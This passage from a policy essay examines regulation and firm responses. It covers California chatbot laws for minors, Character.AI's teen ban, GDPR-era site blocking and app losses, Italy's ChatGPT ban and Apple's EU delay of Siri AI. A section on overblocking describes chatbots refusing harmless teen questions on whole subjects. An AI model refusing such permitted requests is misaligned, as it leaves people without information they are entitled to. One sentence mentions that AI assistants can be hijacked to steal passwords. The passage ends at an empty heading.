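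SB 243 did not require age prediction, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to build it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the company planned to allow adults some content it had previously blocked, so it needed to identify minors.

Any system that estimates users' ages will misclassify some minors and some adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the adults. It would send 90 minors and 45 adults to the teenage version, so a third of the users there would be adults. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that an adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies can regain full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company. On a service that bars minors from chat, a misclassified adult cannot chat until the company corrects the mistake. A system that flagged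 users less readily would turn away fewer adults but let in more minors.

Other companies also restricted what minors could do without barring them from every chatbot. The Assembly committee's July 2026 list includes Meta's daily time limits and chat summaries for parents, Google's stricter content rules for teenagers who use Gemini, and xAI's children's mode with a PIN.

The lawsuits can explain why Character.AI and OpenAI acted, but not why Character.AI ended open-ended chat while OpenAI built a teenage version. The difference probably lies in what they sell. Character.AI's main product, conversation with invented characters, was also the alleged source of the harm, so a safer version would have had to be a different product. OpenAI could keep uses such as homework help while restricting romance and role-play. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026)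 reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, though Ann O'Leary runs OpenAI's global policy and had reason to stress this.

Character.AI also had fairly little income to lose by excluding teenagers. If they were a tenth of its users, they probably brought in less than a tenth of its income, as teenagers have less money to spend on subscriptions. The true share of minors may have been higher, though. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that Character.AI relied on birth dates that users could easily fake.

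### The bill that Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. That conduct included encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, engaging in sexual exchanges, and putting validation of a child's beliefs above factual accuracy or safety.

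In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that young people needed to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and could not do so if the law kept it from them.

Technology trade groups had made the same prediction. They said a general-purpose chatbot giving ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage an eating disorder that the user had not mentioned, and they could not see how a company could rule this out except by barring everyone under 18. They also complained that companies would have to decide what was factually accurate, for example when a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT about Santa Claus.

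In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, called the veto "deeply disappointing" and blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. It argued that companies had caused the harm through choices they could reverse, such as designing chatbots to simulate intimacy. The legislature had already narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and the worst kinds of conduct. Axios reported in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that Bauer-Kahan offered to work with the governor on a new version, but the governor's office did not reply when it was asked what would satisfy him.

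The sponsors' argument works for an app built to act as a girlfriend, which a company can redesign. Newsom's worry was reasonable for general-purpose chatbots, because the bill's test was what a chatbot might do, not how carefully the company had tried to prevent it. No company can guarantee that its model will never give a harmful answer. Spending more on safeguards would therefore have lowered the risk of a penalty but never made the product clearly lawful, as barring minors would have done immediately.

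### The law that replaced it

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, but in January 2026 the company joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on the same subject, as KQED reported in *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two halted the measure after child-safety groups objected to its loopholes and to how it had been drafted. Legislators included parts of it in SB 1119, which OpenAI backed before it passed. Newsom signed the bill, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026.

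SB 1119's main duties begin on 1 July 2027. An operator that admits minors must assess and reduce the risks to them before it launches or substantially changes a chatbot (full text on GovBuddy's page *SB 1119*, 2026). Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the operator may not send push notifications. The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be sentient and encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child to a crisis line.

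A careful company can pass a "reasonable measures" test, which answers much of Newsom's objection to AB 1064. But the new law also makes it easy to exclude minors. An operator that bars them avoids the risk assessment, the time limits, the audits and the rules on children's data. It only has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. A company that does not want to check ages can treat everyone as a child, but then adults face the two-hour daily limit until the company knows they are adults.

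California has also removed much of the advantage that COPPA gave general-audience services for not knowing which users are children. Under AB 1043, a separate law that takes effect in 2027, parents can set a child's age bracket on a phone or computer. The operating system passes it to apps, and their developers must treat it as the main evidence of age. A chatbot company in California will then usually know which users are children, and will have to choose between protecting minors and barring them.

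Whether a company bans minors will probably depend on its size. OpenAI had already built age prediction and parental controls when it endorsed the bill, so it will spend less on compliance than a rival that starts from nothing. The maximum civil penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A small app with 2,000 child users in California could owe $10 million for one negligent failure that affected them all. Companies with revenue under $500 million need no audit until 2032, but every other duty applies to them. Small companion apps therefore have a strong incentive to ban minors, while large general-purpose services can afford to keep them.

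The threat of lawsuits over the new duties shrank before the bill passed. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July allowed families to claim punitive damages, but the final law does not. It also requires a family that sues over emotional harm to show serious emotional distress. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lobby Newsom in the bill's last days, but it is unclear whether he influenced the amendments.

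SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. Because the deletion has no delayed start date, it will probably take effect in January 2027, six months before the new protections. If so, the law will not require companies to give the three-hour reminders during those six months, though they may continue to.

Newsom signed AB 1709 on the same day. It requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the definition of "addictive features" is so broad that the law amounts to a full ban. Which option a platform chooses will depend on whether it can still make money from under-16s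 without those features.

New York's legislature passed its own bill on chatbots and minors in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The original text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits features it classifies as unsafe for minors but does not ban minors from using chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) writes that legislators in other states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose criticises many of them for copying age verification and blanket bans from social media law, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This approach would preserve minors' access, but parental controls protect only children whose parents use them.

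### Refusing a whole subject

A company can also restrict too much by subject, admitting teenagers but refusing to discuss anything near a forbidden topic. Snap blocked drug-related keywords after concerns arose about its chatbot, My AI. A keyword filter cannot distinguish a teenager who wants to buy pills from one who wants to know whether a friend has taken a dangerous amount. No statute in the Assembly committee's account required the block, so it looks like another response to publicity or fear of liability.

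OpenAI's restrictions are narrower. ChatGPT's teenage version may reduce content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards, according to OpenAI's help page, and it handles sexual, romantic and violent role-play with the same care. Those limits concern how the chatbot treats a subject, so a 15-year-old should still be able to ask how much protein a runner needs.

SB 1119 may push companies toward blocking whole topics for minors. Among other things, it prohibits encouraging disordered eating and attempting to diagnose or treat a child's health problems. It expressly protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, but not information about nutrition or medicine. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to refuse every question from a minor about weight or symptoms, even though explaining what asthma is does not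 amount to diagnosing it.

Researchers could measure overblocking by using a teenage account to ask AI services pairs of questions on the same subject, one dangerous and one harmless. If refusals of the harmless questions rise after July 2027 while refusals of the dangerous ones stay level, the law will have left teenagers with less information without making them safer. OpenAI has begun publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive cases for under-18s, and adding the harmless questions would take little extra work.

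### Whether Character.AI's ban was over-gating

Character.AI went further than SB 243 required and had strong reasons to fear liability, so its ban counts as over-gating. It also counts as real risk reduction if fewer teenagers came to harm. A policy can be both because over-gating concerns how many people a firm excludes, while risk reduction concerns what happens to them.

There are reasons to expect the age limit to help. If prolonged emotional conversation is itself the hazard, as Character.AI's statement implied, filtering out explicit content would not remove it. The company also promised age checks stronger than a typed birth date. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but it also raised doubts about how well the checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

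The ban could also have hurt some of the teenagers it was meant to protect. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the state to issue a public warning because losing a chatbot they had grown attached to might raise teenagers' risk of self-harm. The shrinking daily allowance was a sensible precaution against this. Other users lost something they valued, since people report that companion chatbots give them comfort and a freedom from judgement they do not always find elsewhere.

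Whether the ban worked depends partly on how many minors it removed and where they went. Testers posing as 15-year-olds could estimate how many minors get past the age check. App-use records from a panel of teenagers' phones, covering the months before and after November 2025, would show whether they moved to the friendship and romance apps Replika or Nomi, switched to ChatGPT, or spent less time with chatbots. A teenager who moved to an app with weaker safeguards is worse off but would appear as a success in Character.AI's own figures.

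Suicides are too rare to show whether the ban helped. If 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 200 of the service's two million underage users would do so even if chatbots had no effect, and a drop of ten deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. Surveys of self-harm, sleep and loneliness would be more informative, especially if they compared 17-year-old users with 18-year-olds, who kept their access. If the younger group improved more than the older one after November 2025, the ban probably helped.

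Even that result would not show a full ban was necessary. From July 2027, other companion apps may continue to serve teenagers in California under the one-hour sessions and the restrictions on romance. If those teenagers do as well as the ones Character.AI turned away, a narrower safeguard would have been enough.

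## Withdrawal from markets under privacy law

Character.AI turned away one age group. When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, hundreds of American news sites turned away everyone in the EU, and some app developers deleted their products. Withdrawal can take any of these forms:

| Form | What the firm does | How an outsider can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Full exit | Stops offering the product | It disappears from websites and app stores |
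| Geoblocking | Refuses access to users in certain places | Visit from an address in one of those places |
| Missing feature | Offers a reduced version there | Compare the versions |
| Late launch | Launches there after launching elsewhere | Compare launch dates |
| No launch | Never offers the product there, or anywhere | Often impossible |

Late launches and absent products are hard to count. A product that reaches Europe a year late may have been delayed by legal review, translation or a limited budget, and until it arrives, outsiders cannot tell whether the firm is delaying the launch or has decided to stay away. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) concerns large language models, which firms do launch elsewhere, so researchers at least have dates to compare. An app that a developer abandons before release leaves no trace, so researchers have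 to estimate how many such apps would have appeared without the law.

### How a website shuts out a continent

A publisher can block visitors in Europe by setting its server to check each visitor's IP address, as consent banners do, and to send European addresses a short notice instead of the page. The server also sends a status code, usually 403, "Forbidden", or 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". Because the block depends on where the visitor connects from, it also stops American tourists in Europe.

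Blocking EU visitors costs website owners very little. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) found services that offered to do it for them. The study also tested 7,081 popular websites from London, Frankfurt and Sofia. Seventy-four had loaded in all three cities before 25 May 2018 and loaded in none of them afterwards. Of these, 47, all local news sites, showed a notice that cited the GDPR or legal reasons. Most of the other 27 returned vague errors, such as a gaming site's empty page, which could have been a block or a fault. Withdrawal was therefore rare among popular sites, at about 1% of the sample.

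### Newspapers and their owners

*Forbidden fruit or soured grapes?* (Thurman, Sly and colleagues, 2022) cites a list of 1,129 sites that blocked EU visitors soon after the GDPR took effect. *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe* (South, 2018) reported that about a third of the largest American newspapers were blocking EU visitors in August 2018. South's spreadsheet lists 36 papers as blocking and 76 as open.

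The 36 newspapers represent far fewer than 36 decisions. According to Thurman and colleagues, Tribune Publishing (then called Tronc), New Media Investment Group and Lee Enterprises blocked European visitors from all their newspaper sites, while Gannett, McClatchy, Advance Publications and Digital First Media did not block them. A newspaper's size seems to have made little difference. When Gateway Journalism Review checked from Madrid six months after the law took effect, Lee's paper in St. Louis was unavailable, but McClatchy's paper in nearby Belleville, Illinois, opened normally.

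The Los Angeles Times is a useful test because it changed hands. Tronc sold it in 2018 to Patrick Soon-Shiong, whose spokesperson told Press Gazette that he planned to deal with "the GDPR issue". The paper stopped blocking European readers that December. The Chicago Tribune, which Tronc kept, continued to block them until April 2020.

Lee said that European traffic to its sites was "de minimis", too small to matter, and that blocking it was in the best interest of its local clients (Reints, 2018, *These Major U.S. News Sites Are Blocked in the EU*). This is believable, because even at the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, the average British visitor came 1.4 times a month and opened about 1.6 pages each time, or roughly 27 pages a year. If each page earned one cent in advertising (an invented figure), 100,000 such readers would bring in about $27,000 a year. That would hardly pay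 for a data protection officer, let alone a legal review of several hundred publications.

Publishers were also unsure how to comply. A trade association told reporters that its members did not know which consent tools regulators would accept. Lee gave inconsistent accounts of its plans. Its St. Louis paper described the block as a temporary measure while the company studied the law, but in August 2018 a spokesperson told South that Lee had no plans to comply.

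Some companies withdrew only in part. The owner of Topix, an entertainment news site, blocked Europeans only from its news and forum pages, according to Digiday's *US sites continue to block European visitors post-GDPR*. Instapaper, which saves articles to read later, closed to Europeans while it changed its systems, as Fortune (2018) reported. USA Today, a Gannett paper, sent European readers to a plain "European Union Experience" with less content and most of the advertisements and tracking scripts removed. This took away features but also reduced risk, since those readers were tracked much less.

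European readers lost access to local reporting that sometimes mattered to them. Reints gives the example of coverage of the shooting at the Capital Gazette in Maryland, another Tronc paper.

### How long the blocks lasted

A year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of American news sites still blocked Europeans and another 9% offered them a limited service, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked*. About 90% of Nebraska's sites were closed to Europeans, while 80% of those in California and Nevada were open. Chain ownership probably explains more of this variation than differences in attitudes toward privacy law.

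Two and a half years after GDPR took effect, about 560 news outlets were still refusing at least some requests from inside the EU. The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, found this by accident when its crawlers in Europe kept getting HTTP 451 errors. GDELT's *The Strange Case Of A Rise In HTTP 451 Errors & GDPR* reports that most of the outlets were small and local, and that the majority shared hosting platforms, which probably applied the block to their customers' sites. A few suppliers may therefore have made this choice for hundreds of papers, much as consent platforms did with cookie banners.

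Most larger newspapers resumed serving European readers. By October 2021, nine of the ten largest American newspapers by circulation complied with the GDPR, and only Newsday still blocked, according to Poynter (2021). Subtracting GDELT's count of 560 from the original 1,129 would not show how many sites stopped blocking, because GDELT's count leaves out sites that block with a different code. Both counts are old, and the number of sites that still block in 2026 is uncertain.

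A news site that stayed open to European readers did not necessarily comply with the GDPR, whereas one that blocked them at least stopped collecting their data. Poynter notes that some small papers may never have heard of the law and go on collecting data. One publisher's employee said that his company had worked to comply but did not believe it had to, because it had no European subsidiary for a regulator to penalise. A paper that shared this view and cared less about privacy could have ignored the law and kept its European readers with little risk.

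### Readers who did not come back

Thurman and colleagues tracked British visitors to four American sites that restricted European access and later restored it. Their data came from Comscore, which records the browsing of volunteer panels of about 55,000 people in the United Kingdom and 37,000 in Canada. For each month from July 2017 to July 2021, they divided each site's British visitors by its Canadian ones, because Canadians never lost access. A new paywall or a drop in quality should have affected readers in both countries and left the ratio about the same. They also calculated the ratio for six similar sites that had never blocked anyone.

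| Site | Restriction | Change in visitors while it lasted | Change after access returned | Similar sites that never blocked, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | Full block, 22–23 months | −89% | −61% | −17% to −46% |
| Los Angeles Times | Full block, 7 months | −82% | −55% | −11% to −29% |
| USA Today | Reduced version, 28 months | −59% | −57% | −12% to −46% |
| Us Weekly | Full block, about 19 months | −96% | −44% | −11% to −64% |

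All changes are relative to the ten months before the GDPR. Comscore still recorded visitors during the full blocks because it counted people who reached the notice.

British interest in American news sites was falling anyway, which explains some of the loss. The wider decline accounts for 20% to 53% of the lost visitors at the Los Angeles Times and 28% to 75% at the Chicago Tribune, depending on which rival is the best comparison. All three newspapers did worse than every rival in the comparison, so the restrictions probably did some lasting damage. The evidence of lasting damage to Us Weekly is weak, since two of its three rivals lost more visitors without blocking anyone.

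After USA Today restored its full site, it had less than half its former British audience, yet that audience spent 47% more time there in total than the old one had. Thurman and colleagues suggest that the restricted version left some readers wanting more. Casual visitors may also have left while loyal ones stayed, but that would raise only the average time per reader, not the total. The panel data do not follow individual readers, so they cannot settle the question.

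The payoff model gives withdrawal a value of zero, as if a firm could return later on the same terms. If readers stay away after a block ends, the firm also loses some future profits in that market. That loss should discourage firms that hope to grow in Europe from withdrawing, but it would have mattered little to Lee.

### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) attribute to the GDPR a much larger loss than that of newspapers. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. Because there was no catalogue of all apps, they started with a partial list, looked up each app, added the similar apps that the store suggested, and repeated this until the only unfamiliar suggestions were new releases.

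The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them in 2018. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps also fell by 47.2%. The researchers often discovered an app months after its release, so their counts for the latest quarters would have been low even without the GDPR. To correct for this, they compared only the apps they had found within the same time after release.

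The apps that disappeared had few users, accounting for 3.3% of usage on average, so losing them harmed hardly anyone. Janßen and colleagues were more worried about the apps that were never released. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that halves the number of new apps may also halve the number of successful ones. The data seemed to support this. Apps released after the GDPR had a 45.3% smaller share of usage than earlier generations had at the same age, and the number of new apps fell by almost the same proportion. If the law had stopped only apps that were going to fail, usage would have fallen much less.

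To estimate what users lost, the researchers built a model in which an Android user each quarter picks the new app that offers the most benefit, or picks none. In the model, σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one app replaces another, with 1 meaning perfect substitutes. The researchers estimated σ at 0.361. They then deleted a random 47.2% of the apps available in the second quarter of 2017 and calculated how much benefit remained. They did this 500 times and averaged the results.

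A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If a share s of the apps is left, and most people install nothing new in a given quarter, then

Share of benefit kept ≈ s^(1 − σ)

With s = 0.528 and σ = 0.361, users keep about 66% of the benefit. The full model estimates a 32% loss in consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. This long-run figure describes the market after a smaller generation of apps has replaced every app from before the GDPR, not the market in 2019.

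Deleting apps at random assumes that developers have no idea which of their apps will do well. They seem to have some idea, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, a smaller drop than for new apps overall. Allowing for this reduces users' estimated loss to 17.5%. If apps were easier to replace (σ = 0.75), users would lose only about 13% even with random deletion.

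### Google's clear-out

Critics replied that Google had removed the apps itself and that the decline began too early for the GDPR to have caused it. On 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. It lost another half a million by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, when it began to fall again, and the store lost a further 750,000 apps by October.

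Google had its own reasons to remove apps. In 2017 it warned developers that it would hide or delete apps that asked for sensitive data without a privacy policy, and its software was getting better at spotting clones of popular apps. In December 2017 it announced minimum technical standards aimed at outdated apps. The critics consider this the first major clear-out in the store's ten years. Apple had always reviewed apps by hand and removed old ones. The number of apps in its store stayed level in the first half of 2018 and fell by only about 3% in the third quarter. Europe supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the world's Android apps.

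Their last objection is that the study had no control group. Difference-in-differences needs apps that the law did not affect, and Janßen and colleagues could not find any. They compared developers in the EU with developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. The researchers concluded that the GDPR had affected the whole world. But one would expect the same figures if Google had been deleting apps regardless of where their developers lived.

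Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and decided they came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also reported that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to vanish within a quarter, which the GDPR or a purge of privacy offenders could explain equally well. One of the researchers, Joel Waldfogel, discussed the criticism in the Technology Policy Institute's June 2022 podcast *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. He accepted that Google had done some cleaning up, but said the disappearances were unimportant because so few people used those apps. He considered the fall in new apps the real harm and said it had happened at Apple too, though he described the Apple data as fragmentary.

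### What survives of the app study

The evidence does not support the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. Under the study's own theory, a developer removes an unprofitable app when the law takes effect and not before, yet about 600,000 apps disappeared in March and April, before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of separate developers are also unlikely to have decided to remove their apps on the same day in March. Apps that left the German store also left stores outside the EU. A Korean developer who feared the GDPR could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept it available in Korea, so deletion everywhere suggests that Google removed the apps or that their developers had lost interest in them.

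The critics' explanation based on Google's technical standards cannot account for the loss of apps in spring 2018, because the standards applied only from late 2018. The critics also point to Google's removal of clones and apps that violated privacy rules. This is more plausible, but Google has not published figures showing how many apps it removed and when.

Some developers withdrew apps because of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues surveyed about 650 German developers in October 2019. In that survey, 13.7% said they had taken down at least one app, sometimes only temporarily, and 6.5% said they had deleted one permanently. One developer had removed several small apps because the legal position was unclear. Fines were rare. European authorities had imposed 1,054 on organisations of all kinds by April 2022, so a hobbyist was very unlikely to receive one. The work of figuring out what the law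 required, which 86% of the developers described as an administrative burden, was probably a better reason to give up a small app than the expected penalty.

The fall in new apps is better supported, because Google's clear-out cannot explain why releases also fell by about half at Apple. Still, the GDPR may not have caused the whole fall. Both stores may have been running out of room for new products, and releases on Google Play kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after the GDPR to about 60,000 in 2020. A single change in the law would be more likely to cause one drop than a continuing decline. In the survey, 8.6% of developers said that the GDPR had stopped them from launching an app they had already prepared. This is the most direct evidence of products that never launched, but it leaves out ideas that nobody began to build and developers who had quit.

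The estimated loss to users depends on how much of the fall in new apps the GDPR caused. If it caused half, the shortcut formula gives a loss of about 16%, and less if developers can partly predict success. Janßen and colleagues put the loss at $28.74 per user per year and the gain in privacy, from apps asking for slightly fewer permissions, at between $1.13 and $11.25. The $28.74 is based on random deletion, and with the 17.5% loss it would be about $16. They had little confidence in the price data behind the dollar amounts, and their measure of privacy covers only permissions. The study is therefore good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some new products, but it can't show that the loss exceeded the gain.

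### Why most large firms stayed

Google, Meta and most other large American technology companies kept serving Europe. The best-known explanation is what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, the EU's ability to set standards for companies around the world without any other government's agreement. She argues that this happens when five conditions hold. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The people or things the rules protect must be unable to move elsewhere, which is true of consumers but not of investors' money. Finally, following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for a firm than running a separate version for each market.

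Unlike Google, Lee Enterprises had too few European readers over whom to spread the fixed costs of compliance. Gannett spokesperson Lark-Marie Anton told Poynter that the company's preparations included a privacy team, software to run consent banners across all its sites, a portal for European readers' requests, an outside data protection officer and legal representatives in the EU and the UK.

The single-standard condition is the weakest for websites, because a server can detect a European visitor and respond differently. USA Today ran two versions of its site for more than two years. Even so, sites don't often do this. Early measurements of cookie notices suggested that most websites follow the same privacy rules for all visitors, though some .com addresses showed different notices inside and outside the EU.

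Other governments can strengthen the effect by passing similar laws. According to Anton, a company that meets the GDPR's standard also meets most of the others, including California's, with small variations. California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, and three of the four sites that Thurman and colleagues studied restored full European access between December 2019 and September 2020. The timing may be a coincidence, but a publisher that had to build a system for handling Californians' data requests could serve Europeans at much less extra cost than in 2018, when many had judged that Europe alone was not worth the expense.

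## AI products delayed, withheld or withdrawn

The American publishers that blocked European readers in 2018 were reacting to the GDPR alone. A company that offers an AI assistant in Europe today may also have to comply with the EU AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to give rival services fair access. When a product arrives late, the company usually blames one of these laws, but its explanation needs checking because a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it.

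When a regulator orders a product off the market, the company has to withdraw it whatever its payoffs, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how firms respond to rules. The steps the company takes to return the product to the market are better evidence.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case ten days later. It also issued an emergency ban.

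Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These changes reduced risk, though the opt-out's benefit is clearer because an age check can be as weak as a typed birth date. The commentary argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI had gone four months without making them.

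The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to notify the authority properly of the breach, and lacked age checks for minors. It also ordered a six-month public awareness campaign on radio and television, in print and online. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025. The court annulled the fine and the campaign on 18 March 2026, as the law firm WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) announced.

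According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court ruled that the Garante had lost jurisdiction once OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR's system of lead authorities, the case then belonged to Ireland. The court did not clear OpenAI of the violations. The trade publication PPC Land calls this a structural weakness in European enforcement, because a company can take a case about its past conduct away from one regulator by opening an office in another country. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary counts OpenAI's European presence among the improvements that regulators won. Both descriptions fit, since the Irish subsidiary gave Europeans a company they could hold responsible but also ended the only case that had produced a fine.

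Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on the launch period. So far, OpenAI has paid no GDPR fines for launching first and dealing with privacy later. Italy's ban had more effect than its fine. The ban came ten days after the breach and led to changes in the product within weeks, whereas the fine took another nineteen months and no longer stands. A chatbot company has more to fear from suddenly losing a whole country's users than from a fine it can challenge for years.

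Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. OpenAI faced the same regulator under the same law, so the difference in outcome probably reflects differences between the companies. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to return quickly, while DeepSeek may have had less to gain from Italian users or been unable to explain its data practices in terms the Garante would accept.

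### Pauses in training on Europeans' posts

Regulators have also stopped AI companies from using data while leaving their products on the market. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the models' output.

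Legal uncertainty convincingly explains much of that delay. In 2024 the authorities had not agreed on when a company may train a model on personal data without consent. The Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, the board issued one in December 2024, and Meta restarted five months later. Meta's revisions also reduced the risk to the people whose posts it used, but only for those who knew about the plan and could therefore use the objection procedure.

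In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop the social media company X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. According to a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, no lead authority had used such powers against AI before.

In both cases European users kept the service they already had, so these pauses do not count as missing products. They matter for prediction because they show a regulator getting changes quickly by threatening to interrupt a company's plans, at a time when its power to fine looked weak. In the month that the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million GDPR fine. The Luxembourg court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed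 fault and proportionality.

### Siri AI on European iPhones

On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can act inside other apps, and announced that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple Watch owners there cannot use it either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Developers in the EU cannot test the new features for their own iPhone apps. Siri AI was released on European Macs, but in October it was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

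The DMA requires a gatekeeper to let rivals use the same operating system features that its own services use. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that, under the Commission's interpretation, Apple would have to let any AI assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps from the day Siri AI launched. Researchers have shown that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants the same abilities more safely, but the Commission rejected Apple's proposal to phase this in over eighteen months while Siri AI was already on sale.

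A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching a product, and rivals' access would depend on the user's consent. In the Commission's view, Apple offered no concrete proposal that would comply and asked only for an exemption of eighteen months or more, which could have entrenched Apple in a new market before anyone else could compete in it.

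Both sides agree that the plan would have given Siri AI a head start of up to eighteen months, but they disagree about whether security justified it. Apple's security concern is serious, because an assistant that can spend money and send messages is dangerous if misused. But the DMA already allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its operating system. Apple could also have met the concern by holding Siri AI back until the Trusted System Agent was ready and launching them together, though it would have lost the head start.

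Legal uncertainty is a weak explanation for the delay, because Apple asked the regulator what the law required and got an answer it disliked. Apple objects to the burden of the rule, which may well be heavy. Uncertainty would better describe the Meta case.

Apple released Siri AI in Europe on the Mac but not on the iPhone. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to the assistant on both devices. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) points out that Apple is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act for iOS and iPadOS but not for macOS. Whatever Apple's motives, that competition law is the only one of the three that can explain the difference.

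Google faces the same duty on Android and has responded differently. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. It sent Google its draft measures in April. Such proceedings carry no fine. Gemini was in use while Google argued about access, which suggests that the duty does not force a gatekeeper to hold a product back. The comparison is imperfect, since Gemini was on phones before the proceedings began, while Apple would have had to launch a new product after the Commission had rejected its plan. Openly doing so would have been reckless, because fines under the DMA can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

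### Withholding a feature to win a concession

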